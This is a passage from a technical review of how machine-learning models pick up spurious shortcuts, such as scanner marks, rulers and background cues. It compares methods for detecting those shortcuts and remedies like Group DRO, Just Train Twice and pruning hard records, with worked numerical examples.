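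With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the early growth rate is 0.2 a day and the peak is 30% of the population. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, the growth rate is again 0.2, but the peak is only 4.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The table shows the copies' results on ordinary pictures, deliberately degraded versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

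| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its score on degraded ones. Still, scores fell by an average of 56 points on pixelated pictures, much more than the networks differed from one another, so most of the loss was common to all of them.

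The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. They also measured how closely each version's tendency to link occupations with men or women matched the real proportions in American jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the sentences could be answered without using gender.

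In another experiment, ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the usual test. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

Underspecification differs from the marker example, in which the artefact may improve the usual test score. When it does, training favours using the artefact, and retraining with new seeds may produce the same fault each time. Agreement between retrained models is therefore not evidence that they are free of shortcuts. Simplicity bias could lead all of them to rely on an artefact if it is much easier to learn than the core feature.

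Differences between seeds can also come from a training run that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared versions of a 410-million-parameter language model trained with different seeds. Two versions differed from the rest much more than the others did, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training and performed unusually. Checking that all the models do equally well on the usual test helps exclude such cases.

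*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons of medical imaging models. Its simulations add the variation between seeds to the usual statistical uncertainty, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. It takes its estimates of this variation from earlier studies, so it extends the argument of D'Amour and colleagues but does not independently replicate their experiments.

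### Noise, scarce data and real change

Random errors in the test labels can look like reliance on an artefact. Suppose a perfect model diagnoses the same 1,000 patients, but a clerk has recorded the wrong label for a random 10% of each group. The table sorts the patients by their recorded labels.

| Recorded label | Marker-only model, correct labels | Perfect model, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
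| Ill, marker | 0 errors in 90 | 9 in 90 |
| Ill, no marker | 10 in 10 | 81 in 90 |
| Healthy, marker | 90 in 90 | 9 in 90 |
| Healthy, no marker | 0 in 810 | 1 in 730 |

The perfect model appears to miss 90% of patients labelled ill without the marker, because 81 of those 90 patients are healthy. Its apparent accuracy is also 90%, the same as the marker-only model's. The two models differ most clearly on the 90 patients labelled healthy with the marker. The marker-only model flags all of them, while the perfect model flags only nine. Rechecking the labels of the apparent errors would also reveal the mislabelling. This matters for the NIH X-rays, because their disease labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

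Noisy training labels or too little data can cause real failures in a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested both causes with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained networks only on the broad labels, such as "marine mammals", and measured accuracy on the narrower classes.

| Change to the training data | Accuracy on dolphins | Accuracy on mountains |
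|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 90% |
| 75% of the class removed | 64% | 71% |
| 25% of the class mislabelled | 73% | 73% |

Accuracy on the broad classes fell by only two to five points, so much of the damage did not show in the average. A subgroup failure by itself is weak evidence of an artefact, because a lack of data can also cause one. An improvement after adding more records doesn't show which cause was responsible, since more ill patients without the marker would both fill a gap in the data and provide examples that contradict the correlation. Removing only the marker from an image is a better test, because a lack of data would not explain a change in the model's answer.

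A real change in the population can leave accuracy within each group unchanged. If the number of ill patients doubles to 200 and the marker remains on 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, the marker-only model still detects 90% of the ill, and its overall accuracy stays at 90%. The share of its alarms that are correct rises from 50% to 69% because more patients are ill. If the disease changes, such as when a new variant causes milder symptoms, even a model that uses only core features may miss more cases, whether or not they have the marker.

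## Detection methods and how they perform when the answer is known

A radiologist found the chest drains because he happened to look through one model's errors. Methods for detecting artefacts should make such discoveries depend less on luck. Researchers can test a method by planting an artefact and checking whether the method finds it. A fair test also includes models that ignore the artefact, to check that the method doesn't flag those too.

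### Auditing a dataset before training

An artefact can mislead a model only if it helps to predict the label and the model can detect it in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties utility and detectability. The paper's method, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both for every recorded attribute, such as the camera or the patient's age.

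Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, or how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

Doctors sometimes place a ruler beside a mole before photographing it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographed moles are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 80 of the malignant moles and 120 of the benign ones. Then 40% of the moles with a ruler are malignant, compared with 15% of those without.

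Knowing whether a picture contains a ruler reduces the uncertainty about its label from 0.722 bits to a weighted average of 0.682 bits (0.971 for pictures with a ruler and 0.610 for pictures without one). The mutual information is therefore 0.040 bits. G-AUDIT scales its scores so that 1 means the attribute determines the label completely, and the ruler scores about 0.055 on that scale. A score this low can therefore accompany a large difference in risk.

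To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict from the picture whether a ruler is present, then compares its predictions with the records. Because rulers are correlated with malignancy, a network that recognised malignant moles could still partly guess which pictures had contained rulers even if every ruler had been cropped out, with an AUC of (1 + 0.4 − 0.15)/2, or 0.625. G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate networks on the malignant and benign pictures, so that malignancy can't help predict whether a ruler is present.

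This correction suits cases where the disease determines how the picture looks. It can do harm where the inputs influence the label, such as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. Suppose wounds and disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among the patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, so splitting the data by outcome creates an association between wounds and disease that is absent from the full data.

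In *Data AUDIT* (2023), Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on 7,387 skin images. In one experiment, they assigned the images made-up artefact labels that correlated with malignancy but left the images unchanged, so there was no artefact to find. Networks still predicted these labels well above chance, but the corrected measure gave no false detection.

In another experiment, researchers planted real artefacts that correlated with malignancy to varying degrees. The method flagged 32 of 36 combinations. The four it missed all used light image compression, which hardly affected the diagnostic models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger falls in AUC.

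When Pavlak and colleagues applied the method to the collection's real attributes, it ranked image source as the most concerning, followed by skin colour, rulers and purple surgical ink. The ranking left out age, sex and the mole's position on the body because these matter clinically.

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, for the same task. Its records did not include rulers.

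| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could recover an image's original height even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Height is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image. Skin colour had no utility here, although it ranked second in the smaller collection, so an audit's result applies only to the dataset and label audited.

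To estimate how much harm a given utility could cause, Drenkow and colleagues planted a mark that networks could always detect and varied its correlation with malignancy. They then tested the networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the top three attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This test is deliberately a worst case, since few clinics would have a correlation exactly opposite to the one in the training data.

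Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have found known artefacts such as watermarks and chest drains automatically. It could have done so only if someone had recorded which images contained them, and nobody had recorded which horse images contained tags.

A person also has to decide which high-scoring attributes are artefacts. In 34,386 intensive-care records, a placeholder for a missing temperature and the use of a ventilator were both highly detectable. The placeholder is an artefact of record-keeping, but ventilator use is a sign of severe illness.

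Scoring one attribute at a time can also mislead. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex on two of three tasks. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied only on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

### Ranking words by mutual information

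Text needs no separate records of its attributes, because an auditor can count every word. The usual starting point is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often label l occurs with word w and how often it occurs overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\ln\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

Averaging PMI over all combinations of word and label gives the mutual information that G-AUDIT uses. Ranking words by PMI alone favours rare ones, since a word that occurs only once is always perfectly associated with some label. Local mutual information therefore multiplies PMI by the number of times the word and label occur together. Román Jaimes argues that this weighting favours common words too strongly, and multiplies by the logarithm of the count instead.

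The table gives both scores for phrases associated with contradiction in the SNLI sentence pairs. The last figure for "in the" is calculated from the published counts.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share labelled contradiction | Local mutual information | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 3,269 | about 2.2 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1,962 | 8.26 |

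The ordinary score puts "in the" first of all phrases, although it says little about the label. The logarithmic version puts "nobody is" first.

Neither version can distinguish an artefact from a word that is legitimately associated with a label. When *UNMASK* ranked single words in online comments by PMI, the top ten were all insults, which are good evidence that a comment is toxic. The list contained no words for religion, race or other identities, although classifiers often wrongly treat those as signs of toxicity. Word counts also can't detect patterns such as the length of a sentence.

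### Heat maps and clusters of heat maps

A heat map shows which parts of an input contributed to a model's prediction, so it examines the trained model rather than the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to make theirs. It starts with the score for a class and divides it among the neurons that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

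$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 units from one pixel and 1 from another, the pixels get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

Nobody can inspect the maps for thousands of pictures carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them. It works in four steps:

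1. Make a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to those most like it and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use a list of numbers calculated from the links, called eigenvalues, to judge how distinct the groups are. A large jump between neighbouring values indicates well-separated groups.

A person then looks at the groups. For the horses, SpRAy found one group of maps that highlighted horses and riders and another that highlighted hurdles. Two more groups highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed the padding around the aeroplanes.

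The split between upright and wide pictures suggests that SpRAy could miss artefacts that appear in different places from picture to picture. It compares maps by position, so these artefacts may not form a group. An artefact on ten pictures in a large collection would form a very small group, if any. The horse and aeroplane examples also don't measure how often SpRAy raises false alarms.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

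Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both misses and false alarms. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The researchers first confirmed which networks had learned the artefact by adding it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the marked class. They counted networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the artefact, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

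Four heat-map methods then explained the networks' predictions for pictures with the tag. The table shows how closely the average map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Scores of 0.2–0.4 mean weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity.

| Heat-map method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
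| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when a network ignored it. For dogs, the simplest method highlighted the tag more when the network ignored it. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. A more direct test is to remove the tag and check whether the prediction changes. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

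To simulate a user who has no marked pictures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of the two kinds of network on unmarked pictures. They conclude that the maps gave no useful warning. The figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32–0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has no sound version of the model for comparison, and a difference doesn't reveal what is wrong.

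They also tested concept activation, in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures with a tag, and measures how strongly the concept affects a class. The method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. It requires the user to think of the concept in advance. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish the faulty networks from the sound ones.

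Finally, 200 people rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Only some received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
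| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation clearly rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept activation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is not a rejection. The influential pictures made people equally doubtful about both models.

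*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may detect unknown artefacts. Even so, developers should not treat unremarkable heat maps as evidence that a model is sound.

### Tracing a prediction back to training records

Influence functions, which supplied the pictures in the last row of the table, look for the training records behind a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to machine learning. Like Cook's distance, they estimate a record's effect without refitting the model. For a training record z and a test case t, the influence is:

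$$I(z,t)=-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

The last factor is the direction in which the record's loss changes fastest as the weights θ change. H here is the curvature of the average training loss, not the entropy, and it determines how far the weights would move if the record counted slightly more. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test case. A negative result means counting the record slightly more would lower that loss.

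Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia. To find out why, an analyst calculates ℓ(t) as if pneumonia were the right answer and ranks the training X-rays by how strongly they support that answer. If most of the top ones have the same scanner's letter in the corner, the model may be relying on the letter. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies this method to text. It reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the record should make the model less confident in its prediction.

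The estimates can be unreliable in deep networks, where the curvature of the loss can be close to zero. With a single weight, the formula divides the record's gradient by the curvature, so a gradient of 0.02 and a curvature of 0.001 give an estimated movement of 20. If the analyst adds 0.01 to the curvature to keep the calculation stable, the estimate drops to 1.8. A network may have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so the ranking of records can depend on such choices. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory breaks down for these models, but they found that the approximations can still be useful, for example for finding errors in a dataset.

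Artefacts usually affect groups of records, which causes a further problem. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can change the weights a lot, which makes an estimate based on tiny changes inaccurate. The paper's correction improved the estimates for linear models. Poor estimates may be one reason why influence functions failed to remove planted patterns in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

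Adebayo and colleagues found that marked training pictures did rise in the ranking when a network relied on the mark, but the analyst had to start from a test picture that contained the mark to see this. They also warn that the ranking can give false confidence, because the top-ranked pictures may mostly belong to the same class as the test picture even if the mark is what connects them.

### Records the model gets wrong

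A less demanding approach is to train a model briefly and list the records with the highest loss. If the model has learned an artefact, examples that conflict with it should be on the list. Mislabelled records and correctly labelled ones that are hard to classify should be there too.

The cows and camels example shows how badly this can fail when the aim is to find mislabelled records. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the errors are spread evenly, and the model uses only the background.

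| Type of record | Number | Model agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, correct label | 931 | Yes |
| Usual background, wrong label | 19 | No |
| Unusual background, correct label | 49 | No |
| Unusual background, wrong label | 1 | Yes |

The model's predictions differ from 68 labels, and 49 of those labels are correct. An analyst who deleted all 68 records as labelling errors would remove every correctly labelled cow on sand and camel on grass. A model trained on the remaining records could fit their labels from the background alone, without learning the shape of either animal.

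The list is also the wrong place to look for the artefact itself. A model that relies on the scanner's letter can easily classify the X-rays that contain it, so those X-rays have low loss. If there are no conflicting examples, the list will not show the artefact at all.

A very accurate model may make too few errors for remedies that rely on them. One such remedy trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. *UNMASK* had to leave it out for online comments because the first model got only about 3% of its training records wrong, and the second would not train properly with so few errors.

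### Discovery followed by a causal check

*UNMASK* starts its search by having a language model read small batches from a sample of 5,000 training texts, without their labels, and propose recurring patterns that should not be necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

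If the statistical filter tests 100 patterns against three labels at the usual 5% level, about 15 of the 300 combinations will pass by chance. *UNMASK* therefore tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests, then repeats the test on records it had set aside. Even at the 5% level, the second test would leave fewer than one of those 15 on average.

*UNMASK* next examines the classifier's answers on conflicting examples, such as sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions. If the classifier still often calls them contradictions, the negation goes on to the causal check. In this check, a language model (GPT-4o) rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model (Qwen3-32B) checks the label. *UNMASK* then measures the average change in the classifier's probability for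 the suspect label.

The search selected ten patterns in sentence pairs from MultiNLI. The causal check confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model with stronger pretraining. The confirmed patterns included negations and words shared between the two sentences, which earlier studies had shown to mislead such classifiers. This makes the test close to one with a known answer, although nobody had planted the patterns.

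The check is needed because a pattern can strongly predict a label without a classifier relying on it. In one rejected pattern, the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, compared with 2.86 times as high for the word "never" alone, but neither classifier relied on the pattern.

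As a control, *UNMASK* examined film reviews, where words such as "excellent" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. The causal check confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, which shows that the method avoids one kind of false alarm. It doesn't show that the classifier didn't use these words, because an edit that keeps the review positive may replace "excellent" with "superb", which should leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

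The edits are fairly reliable. People checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but the edits can still change other things about a sentence. When a text contained several suspect patterns, the method usually removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

The first two stages also work without a classifier. In a set of human preferences between answers from language models, *UNMASK* found patterns in length, headings and apologetic refusals. These are only candidates, because there was no reward model to test. In one part of the set, none of 95 candidates passed the filter. Either the data there had no surface artefacts or the programs couldn't express them. Writing style and topic, for example, are hard to define in a one-line program.

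### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of proposing patterns in the input, researchers can look for concepts inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable parts. It takes a list a of N activations, converts it into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from that. A typical version is trained to minimise:

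$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{M}|h_k|,\qquad M>N$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations â, and the second keeps most of the M entries at zero. Researchers then name each entry based on the texts that activate it, such as "regular expressions". If an entry for hospital names were active whenever a model diagnosed pneumonia, that would suggest a shortcut. Researchers could test this by changing the entry and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

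*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies with mixed results. One success is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on computer code. Adjusting its entries for regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns, improved a model's performance on tasks involving them. In other studies, the same adjustment worked on some inputs but failed or had side effects on others.

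The entries also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In one case, an entry associated with refusing requests was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. This is a serious drawback for finding spurious correlations, because the autoencoder can have the same problem as the model it is supposed to explain. If every doctor in the autoencoder's training text is a man, an entry that responds to male doctors could represent the profession or the sex, and no example in that text can show which.

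These cases show that an entry can be a useful lead, but they give no miss rate because none of them involved planting an artefact and counting how often the autoencoder found it.

### Anomaly detectors with shortcuts of their own

An analyst might use an anomaly detector to search a collection for odd records. Such detectors learn from normal examples without labels, so they can't learn a correlation with a label, but they can still respond to artefacts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied responded to artefacts in at least some cases.

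*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines a simple detector for factory defects. The detector compares a photograph with normal ones pixel by pixel, adds up the squared differences, and classes the photograph as defective if it is far from all the normal ones. It worked surprisingly well for five kinds of product, including bottles and toothbrushes.

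Heat maps showed that part of the detector's score came from the background. The researchers separated the maps into coarse and fine detail, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from fine detail unrelated to defects. They predicted that the detector would fail without that detail, and tested this by shrinking the photographs with different software that smooths them properly. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the new software produced better photographs.

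Better photographs can make a detector miss defects, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the detector scores each photograph by adding up the squared pixel differences from the nearest normal photograph. If 10,000 background pixels each differ by 0.1, they add 100 to the score, and a scratch that makes 50 pixels differ by 1 adds another 50. A threshold of 120 then separates scratched products (150) from normal ones (100). If smoothing reduces the background differences to 0.02, the background adds only 4, so the scratched product scores 54 and passes inspection.

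Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar fault in PubMedCLIP, a medical image model that developers use as a basis for other classifiers. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier with X-rays from two sources. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no errors on X-rays from one source, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 from the other. Heat maps for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP rated two X-rays as similar partly because both had writing on them. Any other classifier built on PubMedCLIP could have the same fault.

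Heat maps performed better here than in Adebayo and colleagues' study, and nobody needed to know which source each X-ray came from. But writing on an X-ray is easy to recognise as an artefact once a map highlights it. The artefact in the factory photographs was invisible, so the researchers needed a special kind of map and a follow-up experiment.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the user must already have or suspect.

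| Method | Needs | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit (G-AUDIT) | Recorded attributes and labels | Attributes that predict the label and are detectable in the input | Anything nobody recorded |
| Word statistics | Labelled text | Words and phrases that go with a label | Length, structure and style |
| Individual heat maps | The model and pictures with the artefact | Visible marks | Blur and other diffuse artefacts |
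| Clustered heat maps (SpRAy) | Many pictures and someone to interpret the groups | Repeated marks nobody suspected | Rare marks and marks that move |
| Concept activation | Examples of the suspected artefact | Reliance on a visible artefact | Artefacts nobody thought to test |
| Influence functions | The model's weights, its training data and a revealing test case | Records behind one prediction | The joint effect of a group |
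| High training loss | Labels and a first model | Conflicting examples, mixed with labelling errors and hard cases | Artefacts without conflicting examples |
| Proposed patterns and edits (UNMASK) | Labelled text, a classifier and two language models | Surface patterns the classifier relies on | Patterns a short program can't express |
| Sparse autoencoders | The model's internal activity and varied text | Concepts that may influence an answer | The difference between concepts that always occur together |

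## Trials of remedies: removing, reweighting or keeping the records

Trials of remedies also provide evidence about causes. If a network makes an error after training on a full collection, but not after training without certain records, those records helped to cause the error. These trials need a control, usually removing the same number of records at random, because any removal changes a network somewhat. A remedy that fails is weaker evidence, because if two groups of records carry the same artefact, removing only one group may change nothing.

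In this section, removing records means training a new network without them. Yang and colleagues could not remove a planted pattern from networks that had already learned it.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training records into groups by label and spurious feature, then look for the settings θ that solve:

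$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of records in group g. For the cows and camels, the background rule has a loss of 1 for cows on sand, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.08 in every group. Group DRO therefore selects the shape rule, even though only 50 of the 1,000 pictures conflict with the background rule.

During training, each group has a weight that grows while its loss is high, and each step reduces the weighted sum of the losses. The method requires a group label for every training record.

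The method can fail if the network memorises the exceptions. Once every training record has a loss near zero, so does the worst group, and little loss remains for the new objective to reduce. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
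| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity faces | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Celebrity faces | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity faces | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement under standard regularisation, though their own result for Waterbirds rose by 17 points.

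Regularisation alone made results worse on both image datasets, although weight decay had weakened the planted patterns in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A network that can't fit every record has to get some wrong, and in ordinary training the errors fall first on the smallest groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. Giving such small groups more weight helped a lot, so their pictures must have contained useful information that ordinary training underused.

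Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training records in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. A group with a hundredth as many records as another gets ten times the adjustment.

### Training twice

Labelling every record's group can be expensive. For online comments, somebody would have to mark every religion, race or other identity that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's errors instead:

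1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early so that it can't memorise the exceptions.
2. List the training records it gets wrong.
3. Copy each of those records λ times and leave the others as they are.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged collection.

If the first model uses only the background to tell cows from camels, it gets the 50 conflicting pictures wrong. With λ = 19, these count as 950 pictures, as many as the ordinary ones, so the background no longer predicts the animal.

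Across Waterbirds, the celebrity faces, MultiNLI and online comments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still needs group labels on a small validation set, which Liu and colleagues found essential for choosing λ and the length of the first stage.

The list of errors can also include mislabelled records. In the earlier version of the example with 2% of labels wrong, copying every record on the list 19 times would raise the share of wrong labels in the collection to 16%. Memorisation-aware training puts similar emphasis on records that a biased model gets wrong, so it could have the same problem.

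### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, retrains only this layer. As Delzer and Bender (2026) describe it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the developer draws the same number of records from every group, freezes the earlier layers, and trains the last layer on the balanced set for a few passes.

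Only the records in the balanced set need group labels, but the smallest group limits the set's size. If there are only 25 pictures of cows on sand and 25 of camels on grass, a balanced set of all four groups can have at most 100 pictures. It is better to use records that the network has not trained on, because it has almost no loss left to reduce on records it has already memorised.

When this method works, it shows that the network had learned the core feature but was giving it too little weight. That seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored complex features altogether, but networks tested on Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which may already have taught them to recognise birds.

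### Pruning the hardest records

Mulchandani and Kim remove records instead of reweighting them. They train a first network for one to ten passes, score each record with the difficulty measure from their planted-line experiment, remove the hardest records and train a new network.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from the version of the celebrity faces in which half of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. That 10% is 250 photographs, or 2.5% of the training set, by the counts in the paper's appendix, though the paper gives the figure as 1%. Removing the easiest 97% of these men instead brought no improvement, so the remaining hard photographs, about 75, were enough to keep the network relying on glasses.

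This is a strong result because the control removed far more records than the treatment. But labelling errors could explain part of it. Delzer and Bender note that some labels in this face collection are known to be wrong. A woman with glasses mislabelled as a man would be very hard for the first network, and would directly train the second to associate glasses with men.

In practice, a developer may not know which photographs contain the artefact. Mulchandani and Kim distinguish two situations:

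- If the artefact is a weak signal, it hardly affects the difficulty scores. Men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard, so a first model's errors could not identify them. Pruning the hardest records in each class then removes some of the harmful ones without any group labels.
- If the artefact is a strong signal, records that carry it look easy. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the records contained almost half of those with the spurious feature, and the hardest quarter contained only 15%. Pruning the hardest records overall would mostly remove conflicting examples, so the method needs group labels to prune only within the groups that carry the artefact.

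In the first situation, pruning improved accuracy on women with glasses. It also helped on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with distracting backgrounds, where the network mistook a smaller share of dog sleds for skis, which appear with similar snow, trees and hills. The paper presents both results only as charts.

The next table covers the second situation, with every method's worst-group and average accuracy as Mulchandani and Kim report them.

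| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last layer retrained | Balanced set and validation set | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
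| Hardest records pruned | Training and validation sets | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Mulchandani and Kim describe their results as state of the art, but Group DRO did better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, pruning beat retraining the last layer by less than one point in the worst group but had a clearly lower average. Different training conditions also make the table hard to interpret. Ordinary training scores 74.8% on Waterbirds in the table but 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study, and that gap is larger than any difference between the four remedies.

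The paper concludes that a developer need only remove a few hard training instances, but the shares it tested were 25–75% on Waterbirds and 20–33% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it also made the two classes equal in size, which could account for some of the gain. The method involved no tuning on a validation set, but a developer still has to choose how much to prune and when to measure difficulty.

### When pruning removes a whole class

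People usually prune data to save computing time and judge the result by average accuracy. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) compared several pruning methods by worst-class accuracy and found that pruning can produce highly biased classifiers.

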